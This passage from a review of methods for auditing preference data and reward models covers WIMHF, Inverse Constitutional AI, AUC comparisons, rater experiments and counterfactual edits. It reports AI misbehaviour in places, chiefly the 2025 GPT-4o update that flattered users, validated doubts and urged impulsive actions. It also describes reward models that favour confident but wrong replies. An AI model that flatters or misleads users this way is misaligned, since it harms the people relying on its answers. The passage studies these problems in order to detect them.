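Developers often train reward models on several datasets at once. Suppose joking responses win 60% of the pairs in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size. If the reward model can't distinguish the two datasets by their prompts, its best prediction is that jokes win 50% of the time, so it learns no preference for or against them. If the first dataset is three times as large, the best prediction is 55%, and the model favors jokes even on prompts from the second dataset, where they lose most pairs.

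If the prompts in the two datasets look different, the model can learn both preferences, and its score for a joke will depend on which dataset a new prompt resembles. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or have unexpected effects, but they didn't test this by training on a mixture. For refusals, Arena's votes could undo some of what a developer wanted the model to learn from HH-RLHF.

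### Where annotators differ

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all labelled the same pairs in MultiPref. Verbosity has a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The strengths for structured formatting are in the same order. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may rely on simpler rules of thumb. The experts may also have disagreed with one another more, since less consistent labels would bring every strength closer to zero.

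Community Alignment records who made each choice, which allowed Movva and colleagues to estimate preferences person by person. They fitted a separate length-controlled regression for each annotator and then assumed that the true coefficients follow a normal distribution across people:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Here β_{j,a} is annotator a's coefficient for feature j, β_j is the average across annotators, and τ_j measures how much annotators differ. For prose instead of lists, the average is −0.37 and τ is 0.42, nearly twice as large as for any other feature. An estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose, although the dataset as a whole favours lists more strongly than anything else. This percentage is the share of an assumed normal curve that lies above zero, not a count of individuals, and the rounded figures given here put it at about 19%.

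The same calculation for sustainability, where the average is −0.28 and τ is 0.22, implies that about 10% of annotators favour responses that emphasise it. The ranking of features by how much annotators disagree about them also seems fairly stable. When the researchers split the annotators into two halves and ranked the features in each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

Some of the disagreement correlates with demographics. Preferences between prose and lists vary with age, gender and education, and preferences about cultural or spiritual reflections vary with politics. Movva and colleagues publish only significance levels for these comparisons, so readers can't tell which groups prefer what, or by how much.

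## How much of people's choices the descriptions account for

A method can describe several real preferences and still miss most of what decided people's choices. One way to check is to compare how well two models predict choices in held-out pairs. The first is a simple model given only how each description applies to a pair, and the second is given the full text of both responses. If the descriptions captured everything in the responses that people reacted to, the first model would predict as well as the second. Any shortfall estimates how much the descriptions leave out. Even the second model will make mistakes, because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so comparing the two scores is more informative than looking at either alone.

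A description can predict people's choices well without identifying what caused them. A list of descriptions can also omit a rare preference, perhaps one for flattery, and predict almost as well.

### AUC

Movva and colleagues measure how well they predict people's choices by AUC ("area under the curve"). Each pair of responses, A and B, gets a score equal to the predicted chance that A wins. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that A won has a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that B won.

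Suppose A won three pairs, which the model scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and B won two, which it scored 0.45 and 0.2. Comparing each pair that A won with each that B won gives six comparisons. The pair that A won has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.45), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy only counts how often the model picked the winner, which is 80% here with a cut-off of 0.5. If the score of 0.4 had been 0.01, accuracy would still be 80%, but the AUC would fall to 0.67.

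Earlier work mostly reported accuracy. In 2024, Dunlap and colleagues found that VibeCheck's scales predicted 61% of people's choices between models on Chatbot Arena. Without a comparison to a model given the full text, that figure doesn't show how much the scales missed.

### WIMHF against a reward model

For five datasets, Movva and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, as a reward model that reads the full text. They compared it with two logistic regressions, one using the full embedding difference and the other using only WIMHF's 32 features. The last column of the table shows how much of the reward model's improvement over chance the 32 features retain.

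| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | WIMHF features | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

On HH-RLHF, for example, the features improve on chance by 0.087 and the reward model by 0.289, so the features retain 30% of the reward model's improvement. The 67% is the average of the five shares. Dividing the average improvements instead, 0.172 by 0.266, gives 65%. Both figures compare two imperfect predictors, so they don't mean that the features explain two thirds of people's choices. On Arena, the features retain 93% of the improvement largely because the reward model doesn't improve much on chance either.

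The features retain 84% of the improvement achieved with the embeddings. On average, the reward model outperforms the features by 0.094, but it also outperforms a regression on the full embeddings by 0.063, so most of the loss happens before the autoencoder simplifies anything. The embeddings leave out the prompt and compress each response into a single list of numbers, so they may lose details that a reward model can use. The missing third is thus weak evidence that people's preferences are hard to put into words, since much of it may come from ordinary differences that this embedding model doesn't represent well.

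Using a larger reward model hardly improved predictions of people's choices. On Community Alignment, the best model with 8 billion parameters predicted 68.7% of held-out choices, and the best with 3 billion predicted 68.6%. Inconsistent labels may account for much of the remaining error, but the reward model's accuracy isn't a strict upper limit, since a much more capable model might still find something that both of these missed.

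An LLM judge given only the features' names would probably predict people's choices less accurately, because the names describe the features only approximately. The figures also mostly exclude questions with objectively correct answers.

Some of the unexplained variation comes from differences between people. Movva and colleagues fitted a general model to Community Alignment annotators who had labelled few pairs. Then, for each of the more active annotators, they adjusted only the model's existing coefficient for prose versus lists. With up to 16 conversations per person, this produced a small gain in AUC, of up to 1.1%.

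In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) measure completeness without using people's choices. They have a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options, condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and find a direction in the embeddings for each. The dimensions capture 14 to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot responses. These percentages are weak evidence about preferences, because a small difference in the embeddings can still determine which option someone chooses. The options compared were also drawn at random from the whole collection, so much of the variation between chatbot responses is probably due to subject matter.

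Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments with people were more encouraging. About 450 participants chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and about 450 others chose between films. A preference model that used only the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one that used the same number of random directions. A short list of dimensions can therefore include differences that matter for choices even if it covers little of the variation between texts. They did not run this experiment on chatbot responses.

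### WIMHF and Inverse Constitutional AI on the same data

Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), using each method's top ten descriptions on each of five datasets, or 50 per method. For each method and dataset, they fitted a regression that predicted choices from the ten descriptions and the difference in length, and counted the descriptions with statistically significant coefficients. They then fitted another regression for each dataset using all 20 descriptions from both methods.

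| Dataset | WIMHF alone | ICAI alone | WIMHF, joint | ICAI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

Descriptions that overlap do worse in the regressions. If "gives more detail" and "explains more thoroughly" pick the same responses, neither adds much once the other is included, and at least one is likely to lose significance. This favours WIMHF, whose autoencoder encourages features to differ from one another, over ICAI, which ranks its principles individually.

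On Community Alignment, ICAI missed the annotators' dislike of sustainability advice and luxury recommendations, as it had missed unsafe responses and formatting on Arena. Its significant principles were broader, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. Movva and colleagues don't list what WIMHF missed, but the joint regressions show that 21 of ICAI's principles across the five datasets predicted choices in ways that WIMHF's top ten features did not. On PKU-SafeRLHF, all eight of ICAI's significant principles stayed significant alongside WIMHF's ten features, while the number of significant WIMHF features fell from eight to four. Movva and colleagues conclude that the two methods can complement each other.

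This comparison comes from the paper that introduced WIMHF. It used the code and settings published by Findeis and colleagues, except that it asked for ten principles instead of the default five, and it reports that the pattern holds with five. But the regressions seem to have used the autoencoder's graded values for WIMHF and an LLM judge's verdicts on which response fits a principle better for ICAI. Graded values can carry more information than a verdict, and they don't depend on whether a feature's description is accurate. A fairer test would have the same judge apply both sets of descriptions.

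The count also doesn't measure effect size. With tens of thousands of pairs, a description that shifts choices by one or two percentage points can be statistically significant. A list with three strong predictors could therefore predict choices better than one with seven weak ones.

### A list doesn't decide between its own entries

Even a complete list of principles wouldn't settle which response to choose when the principles disagreed. Clifford and colleagues divide predicting a choice into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles. For each pair, an annotator records whether each principle favours response A, response B or doesn't apply. An executor combines these votes into a choice. All three can be language models, but the executor can also be a fixed rule.

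Take the first section's pair about US presidential elections, with its honest apology and its confident but wrong explanation. Suppose an annotator applies an invented list of three descriptions:

| Description | How often it is right when it applies | Response it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Admits what it doesn't know | 70% | Apology |
| Gives specific information | 60% | Explanation |
| Is well structured | 58% | Explanation |

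A majority vote of the three descriptions chooses the explanation by two to one. A priority rule, which uses only the most accurate description that applies, chooses the apology. Both rules rely only on the list. The majority vote may count one preference twice, since specific answers are often well structured too, but the list doesn't show whether it does. An LLM judge could choose either response. It might also base its choice on the incorrect number of electors, which none of the descriptions mentions, in which case the list would not explain its choice.

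Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six language models, and selected 30 principles for each of the 18 combinations. On average, an LLM judge that read the principles predicted 64.5% of held-out choices, compared with 60.7% for a majority vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs.

When the judge and the majority vote choose different responses, exactly one of them matches the human choice. The averages imply that the judge matched it in about 57% of these cases, so its way of combining principles was only slightly better than a majority vote on these pairs.

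The judge's lead may come partly from its own preferences rather than from a better understanding of the principles. It reads the responses themselves and can fall back on its preferences when a principle is vague. Clifford and colleagues attribute part of its accuracy to these preferences.

Clifford and colleagues give an example in which two different lists of principles predict about equally well. On PRISM, the principles that DeepSeek v3.1 discovered and applied predicted 65.7% of held-out choices, and those from GPT-4o-mini predicted 66.0%. Several of DeepSeek's principles are about relationships and understanding the user's worries, while GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to say more and giving advice about cash flow. The researchers chose this pair because the scores were so close, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Many of the principles would apply to very few conversations,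 which suggests that the judging models' own preferences produced much of both scores.

None of the principles printed in the paper for AlpacaEval or PRISM mentions flattery. This is weak evidence that flattery didn't influence people's choices, because quite different lists of principles can reach the same accuracy.

### The same principle, different votes

A principle's wording doesn't fully determine how the annotator votes. When two different models both marked an ICAI principle as applying to a pair, their votes on which response it favoured matched 72% of the time according to the paper's tables, or 73% according to its abstract. Guessing would give about 50%. When a single model voted twice on the same principles, its votes matched 81% of the time.

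Clifford and colleagues take the gap between 72% and 81% as evidence that models interpret the same words differently. But the 81% is at least as troubling, because it means a model contradicted its own earlier vote about a fifth of the time. Switching to another model added only about eight or nine percentage points of disagreement. Much of the problem may therefore be that the principles, or the pairs, don't support a definite answer. The annotator was also instructed to choose a response when uncertain and to answer "none" only if a principle truly couldn't apply, which probably turned many near-ties into arbitrary votes.

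The averages also mix stronger and weaker models. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with each of the others only 65 to 67% of the time, while DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other 80% of the time, about as often as a typical model agreed with itself. Better annotators might therefore reduce the disagreement between models considerably, but combining their votes would still require a rule.

### What refining the principles changes

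Many of ICAI's principles were too narrow to be useful. For AlpacaEval with DeepSeek v3.1, the median principle on the final list applied to 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs. Median accuracy was 100%, which is easy to reach on two pairs. On the test set, the median principle applied to no pairs, and average accuracy fell from 88% to 59%.

Clifford and colleagues developed a refinement called ICAI+, which tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and drops those that rarely apply or are seldom right. If a principle is only moderately accurate, the model that proposes principles is given examples that the principle got right and wrong, and rewrites it, often by adding an exception. For example, one rewritten principle favours concrete details except when the prompt asks for brevity. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on AlpacaEval, the median share of training pairs to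 which a principle applied rose from 4% to 64%.

| Executor | Held-out accuracy, ICAI | Held-out accuracy, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The refinement helped the fixed rules much more than the judge. A majority vote, which anyone can check by hand, came within a percentage point of the LLM judge, and the two now agreed on 78% of pairs instead of 73%. The gain for the fixed rules is more valuable for auditing a dataset, because a majority vote's accuracy comes entirely from the recorded votes. The exceptions make a principle more precise but also harder to apply. Agreement between different models' votes hardly changed, at 73%, and the models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied at all.

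Single decision trees did worst, possibly because they represent counts inefficiently. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d principles exactly. For 29 principles that is 16,384, far too many to read or to determine from a few hundred pairs. A small tree can use only a few of the principles. If people weigh many small considerations, a short set of if-then rules will describe their choices badly even when every consideration is on the list. The refined majority vote's lead over the priority rule also suggests that people weigh many considerations, but it is only two percentage points and within the margin of error.

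How the program selects principles affects what a reader learns more than it affects accuracy. ICAI's default ranking produced lists full of near-duplicates. One list for AlpacaEval had separate principles for being descriptive and elaborate, giving detailed justification, giving specific examples and giving more detailed steps, all of which tend to favour longer responses. Choosing principles for how well they worked together gave a more varied list, but the two kinds of list were about equally accurate on held-out pairs.

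### Preferences that resist description

Better discovery, annotation and combination might close the remaining gap, or people may respond to qualities that nobody can state well enough for a judge to recognise. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure the part of preference that can't be described. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements and organised them into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are votes, verdicts and prizes, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many upvotes a joke received. None are comparisons between chatbot responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference data.

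For each task, they compared a model that read the full text with one that used only scores on stated criteria. The criteria came from four automatic methods: HypotheSAEs and three propose-and-check methods called AutoMetrics, HypoGeniC and ExperiGen. Spangher and colleagues turned each criterion into both a program and a written instruction for an LLM judge, and refined the wording until it stopped improving. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is

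$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full text}} - 0.5}$$

The calculation behind Movva and colleagues' 67% also works with written criteria in place of numerical features. For upvotes on short stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full-text model reached 0.792. Since chance is 0.5, the criteria account for 0.165/0.292, or 57%, of the full-text model's improvement over chance.

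The obvious objection is that the search simply missed some criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimate how much those could add with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals caught today already carry a tag from an earlier catch, few untagged ones can be left. Let μ be the share of criteria proposed in the final round that nobody had proposed before, and let G be the AUC that the extended search has gained. The bound on what further searching could add is

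$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For story upvotes, μ was 0.367 and G was 0.015, so the bound is 0.015 × 0.367/0.633, or about 0.009. Even with that added, the criteria would reach only 0.674.

The bound assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. This seems plausible because later rounds kept producing new criteria that barely improved prediction, but the search could still have missed a rare but important criterion. Spangher and colleagues tested the bound by cutting seven completed searches short and checking whether the later gains stayed within it. They report in a footnote that the gains did so in all 30 tests, but the count in their detailed appendix is only 18 of 30, although it is 13 of 16 from the third round onwards. For four tasks, including spotlight papers at conferences and the most-read BBC articles, the bound is large enough that more searching might close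 the gap entirely.

### The gap by field

Only 28 of the 42 tasks have a usable full-text model, so the gap is measured only for those. According to the paper, stated criteria capture at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These figures are for whole fields, and individual tasks can fall well outside them. For example, the criteria capture 72% of predictable preference in the task about whether a software project accepts a proposed change.

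The paper's introduction places humour in the less articulable group but also calls it highly articulable. Both descriptions fit the detailed results if humour is at the top of that group. The criteria capture about 85% for upvotes on jokes, and the published AUCs imply an average of roughly 83% over the five humour tasks with a full-text model. Those figures are far above peer review's 58% for citations and 61% for acceptance. Humour is more unusual in how little of it programs can check, since they capture only about a third of what the written criteria capture, the lowest proportion of any field.

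The gaps tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision. They were widest for votes by large groups and narrowest for selections by experts, who may choose for reasons they can defend.

The tasks closest to preference pairs are those in which people chose among several texts written for the same purpose, such as answers to the same mathematics question. When the full-text model and the criteria picked different answers for the mathematics questions, the full-text model picked the one the questioner had accepted 1.4 times as often as the criteria did.

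### Whether the gap is really beyond words

A full-text model can also score well for irrelevant reasons, such as recognising popular topics or the year a story appeared. Spangher and colleagues looked for such features and corrected for them. For story upvotes, the full-text model's AUC fell from 0.79 towards 0.73 as they corrected for more features. If the criteria's AUC stayed at 0.665, the articulable share would rise from 57% to about 72%. This estimate is rough because the correction could lower the criteria's AUC too, but the size of the gap clearly depends on which features count as irrelevant.

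Better judges and better wording made only modest differences. Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would raise the criteria's AUC by at most 0.031 and perfectly worded instructions by at most 0.05. Combining the scores in different ways didn't help.

But the gap depends on the information the judge has as well as on what words can express. Two people read 50 texts per task that scored high with the full-text model but not on the criteria. They noticed clear writing, surprising turns and novelty. They could name these qualities but often found it hard to explain them further. A judge that reads one text at a time is unlikely to be able to tell whether an idea is new to a field, while a model trained on thousands of texts from that field can learn what is usual there. Showing the judge comparable texts might therefore produce usable descriptions of some preferences that seem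 impossible to put into words.

Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured people's tacit knowledge. They also acknowledge that no expert wrote criteria for the study, so an expert might describe something that all four automatic methods missed.

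## Audits by human readers and annotators' own reasons

The methods covered so far rely on language models to name the differences between responses or to judge them. People can also read the data, either as an alternative to automatic descriptions or to check them. Researchers have coded samples of a dataset by hand, run experiments on raters and collected annotators' reasons for their choices. Developers have also traced a released model's unwanted behavior back to the feedback behind it.

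### Coding a dataset by hand

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, audited HH-RLHF for the human values it contains. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for papers on "human value" and sorted the values they found into seven groups. Five researchers then read 6,501 texts from the dataset and assigned each to a group. To check their agreement, all five independently coded the same 200 texts. Agreement was high, at 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although they had practised together and discussed the categories beforehand.

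The readers assigned 37% of the texts to information seeking, 31% to wisdom and knowledge, and only 3% to justice and human or animal rights. These percentages combine chosen and rejected texts, so they describe what the conversations are about, which depends largely on the prompts, and are weak evidence of what annotators preferred. For example, a request for a recipe is information seeking whichever reply the annotator chooses. The readers also found unethical responses that crowdworkers had chosen.

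Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on the hand-coded texts and ran it on all 338,704 texts in HH-RLHF and on two other datasets. Human checkers found 84% of a sample of 500 labels correct. But the classifier's input was limited to 128 tokens per text, while the average HH-RLHF text has about 950 characters, or very roughly 240 tokens. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are identical up to the last reply. If the classifier kept the beginning of each text, as is usual, the part where the two versions differ was often cut off.

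For *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues read answers from GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models and collected 76 expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". They turned these into text-matching rules, checked the rules by hand and revised them until they were over 90% accurate. They then applied the rules to four feedback datasets, including HH-RLHF.

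| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Contains an expression of uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Zhou and colleagues found that annotators disliked uncertainty, though the researchers had expected them to favour certainty. In direct comparisons, annotators chose uncertain texts 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty and 9% less often than plain texts. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed certainty. A description such as "makes confident statements" may therefore predict choices mainly because it picks out responses that don't hedge.

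A person reading a sample wouldn't notice this difference. In 1,000 chosen and 1,000 rejected texts, they would find about 45 and 50 that express uncertainty, a gap well within sampling error. The rules can detect such small differences because they cover the whole dataset, but they don't measure whether the uncertainty was justified. The comparison also doesn't control for length or correctness, and one of the four datasets is synthetic. The phrase lists come from 2023 models, so they may fit newer models poorly. WIMHF's more recent results, which control for length, also show a dislike of hedging in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

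### Experiments on raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the tone of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, and compared raters' judgements with the facts. It used models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, so its error rates don't apply to current models, but the raters' habits have probably changed less.

In one study, crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, while a separate group rated the same outputs for overall quality. A regression showed that refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and errors in repeating what the prompt said lowered it much less. The crowdworkers who looked for errors agreed least about factual ones.

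In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
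|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones. As a result, the assertive responses looked the most accurate to crowdworkers even though they contained the most errors. Such a rater could easily prefer the confident, wrong explanation of the Electoral College to the honest apology without deciding that confidence matters more than truth.

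The researchers' 300 outputs were split among five instructions, two of which varied the complexity of the language rather than its assertiveness, so each percentage rests on about 60 outputs. By a rough calculation, that is enough to show that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, but not enough to show that they missed more in assertive responses than in those written without an instruction. Besides changing the tone, the instruction to be cautious tended to make responses shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, so raters had less to check.

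Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up, but the crowdworkers had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence for checking two responses for seven kinds of error, and their typical pay was over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes on each pair. Preference annotators are often not told to check facts at all.

Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may seem more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that raters reward tone. The experiment gives somewhat better evidence, since responses written under instructions to be assertive received slightly higher quality ratings and those written under instructions to be cautious received the lowest.

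Zhou and colleagues tested how wording affects trust. They gave 25 people in the US 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each followed by only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that expressed certainty and nearly 90% of the plain ones, but looked up the answer for about 90% of those that expressed uncertainty. People evidently treat plain statements as confident ones, which fits the pattern in the datasets.

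### Asking annotators for their reasons

Part of the Community Alignment dataset includes annotators' written explanations of their choices. Movva and colleagues used these explanations, which WIMHF had not been given, to check the method. For 5,000 pairs, they had GPT-5 judge whether the explanation mentioned any of the four most active features. The explanation mentioned at least one in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

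Explanations often mention something general, such as practical advice, which is probably why even inactive features match a third of the time. If each of the four features had the same independent chance of matching, that chance would be about 21% for an active feature and 10% for an inactive one. GPT-5 was also instructed to ignore direction, so praise for a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The test therefore supports the claim that WIMHF finds things annotators care about, but doesn't show that it correctly identifies which of them annotators like and which they dislike.

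When WIMHF's feature doesn't match an annotator's stated reason, WIMHF isn't necessarily wrong. One annotator chose a plot outline for a 20-minute film because it was "the most structured". The outline gave the length of each part in minutes, and WIMHF's most active feature was about time management. Both descriptions fit the response, but neither proves why the annotator chose it.

Movva and colleagues cite a psychology paper by Nisbett and Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), on why people struggle to describe their own reasoning. Someone may not notice what swayed them and give a reason that merely sounds sensible. If an assertive tone made a response seem accurate, an annotator could honestly write that they chose it for its accuracy. Annotators are even less likely to mention flattery, since few people would write that they chose a response because it agreed with them. Annotators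 can also misreport what a response said. One praised a reply for making clear that the design program Sketch is for iOS, when the reply said macOS.

Hosking and colleagues found further signs that people can't easily separate their reasons. They paired some prompts with responses written for other prompts. Crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

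Asking annotators for reasons can also change their judgements. People who had just looked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. Annotators who know they must justify a choice may choose more carefully than those who just click on a preferred answer, so their reasons may not apply to datasets of quick votes.

### People as a check on automatic descriptions

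Movva and colleagues also ran what they call a basic "sniff test", in which three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 of WIMHF's most predictive features. By median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters did not compare the descriptions with response pairs, so a false description could have passed if it was clear and interesting.

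Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck against a more demanding standard, the ten differences that human annotators had noted between people's answers and ChatGPT's. They matched its top ten scales to eight of these differences, but some matches are loose. For example, they matched ChatGPT's caution in giving advice to the annotators' observation that it shows less bias and harmful content. Three of the ten scales are versions of "longer and more detailed", and none adds anything to the human list.

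VibeCheck's failure to detect made-up facts suggests that people have an advantage in finding them, but only if they know the subject or take the time to check. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors despite instructions to look for them.

Two researchers labelled 101 pairs to check the Feedback Forensics judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Findeis and colleagues also report how often the two picked the same response. The table shows this next to the judge's agreement with the researchers' combined label.

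| Trait | The two people agree | Judge agrees with their combined label |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 89% | 95% |
| More structured formatting | 92% | 89% |
| More confident | 67% | 84% |
| More factually correct | 90% | 64% |

The judge's 84% for confidence is inflated because the combined label treats the trait as not applying whenever the two people picked opposite responses, which removes the hardest pairs. The two people also barely agreed on whether either response was more confident than the other (κ = 0.10). This makes the published strength for confidence less reliable, since strength depends on coverage.

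The low figure for factual correctness is due to the judge, since the two people usually agreed with each other. When Findeis and colleagues asked each model several times and kept only unanimous answers, GPT-5-mini matched the people on 96% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78%. They used a single answer from Gemini as the judge because it was cheaper. These percentages rest on a small number of pairs, but they suggest that language models aren't necessarily poor judges of accuracy.

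### What developers trace after a release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It said that for this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model's responses were supportive but insincere.

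This is evidence about a whole training process, which no analysis of a dataset can provide. But OpenAI published its explanation only after people had used the model, and outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's longer account, Willison (2025) recalls criticising the first statement as "relatively thin" and welcomes the detail in the second.

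WIMHF and Inverse Constitutional AI could not have analysed thumbs ratings directly, because each rating applies to a single response rather than a pair. An analyst could compare liked responses with disliked ones, but the prompts would differ between the two groups, and people may give more thumbs-up in some kinds of conversation than in others.

Findeis and colleagues mention a stranger case from 2026, when OpenAI's models talked about goblins far too often. They attribute this to flawed personality training and cite OpenAI's account, *Where the goblins came from*. If the problem arose in that stage of training, a preference dataset might not have shown it. A program that compared word frequencies in the new and old models' responses could have found it, even though nobody would have put goblins on a list of traits to test.

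Investigations like these can improve later audits. Findeis and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the sycophancy problem for two traits on their list: complimenting the user's question and agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong.

### Cost, coverage and blind spots

Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers 60 pence per pair to look for errors in each response. At that rate, checking every comparison in HH-RLHF once would cost about £100,000. Running HypotheSAEs on 200,000 restaurant reviews costs about $1, but the method identifies only general patterns, not errors in individual texts.

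People therefore usually read samples. Obi and colleagues hand-coded less than 2% of the texts in HH-RLHF. A random sample of 500 pairs has a 61% chance of containing no example of a problem that affects one pair in 1,000. Automatic methods can search every pair, but they may have no feature for the problem or no judge that recognises it.

The categories researchers choose in advance can also limit human audits. Flattery isn't among the seven value groups in *Value Imprint*, the ten kinds of error Hosking and colleagues studied, or the ten traits Findeis and colleagues checked by hand. Of the human evidence described here, only OpenAI's investigation addresses flattery directly.

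Confident false statements are a problem for both approaches. Hurried raters overlook them, embeddings barely reflect them, and some LLM judges rate them as accurate. An automatic description that agrees with crowdworkers' opinions may therefore repeat their mistakes. Readers need time to check facts to find these errors, and automatic methods can help by selecting pairs for them to check, such as those in which the more confident response was preferred. Checking 300 such pairs for 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, whereas reading all 6,501 *Value Imprint* texts for one minute each would take 108.

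## Probing reward models by editing responses

A reward model trained on HH-RLHF can score as many altered responses as a researcher wants to write, whereas researchers can't go back to the dataset's crowdworkers and ask them to judge a pair again with only its tone changed. In a counterfactual edit, the researcher changes one attribute of a response, keeps the rest as nearly the same as possible, and measures the change in score. If nothing else changed, the attribute caused the difference. This conclusion is stronger than a dataset of past choices can usually support, but it applies to the model, not to the people whose choices trained it.

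### One edit and its side effects

Suppose a user asks how long an opened jar of pesto keeps. A language model rewrites a hedged reply to sound confident, and the reward model's score rises from 2.0 to 2.9 (all the scores here are invented). By the Bradley–Terry formula, the confident reply would now win 71% of the time. But taking out the hedges also cut the reply from 20 words to 12. Two more versions separate the changes:

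| Reply | Tone | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, but an opened jar of pesto will probably keep for about a week in the fridge. | Hedged | 20 | 2.0 |
| Opened pesto will probably keep for about a week in the fridge. | Hedged | 12 | 2.6 |
| An opened jar of pesto keeps for a week in the fridge, which is the usual time for fresh sauces. | Confident | 20 | 2.3 |
| An opened jar of pesto keeps for a week in the fridge. | Confident | 12 | 2.9 |

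At either length, the confident tone adds 0.3 points. Shortening the reply adds 0.6 in either tone. Confidence therefore accounts for only a third of the original increase, and by itself would give the confident reply a 57% chance of winning. This comparison is still imperfect because the longer confident reply needed an extra remark about fresh sauces to reach 20 words, which may also affect the score.

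One example says little about a model's general habits, so researchers average over many prompts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias strength towards an attribute A as

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\,\big]$$

where x is a prompt and the two responses differ, ideally, only in whether they have the attribute.

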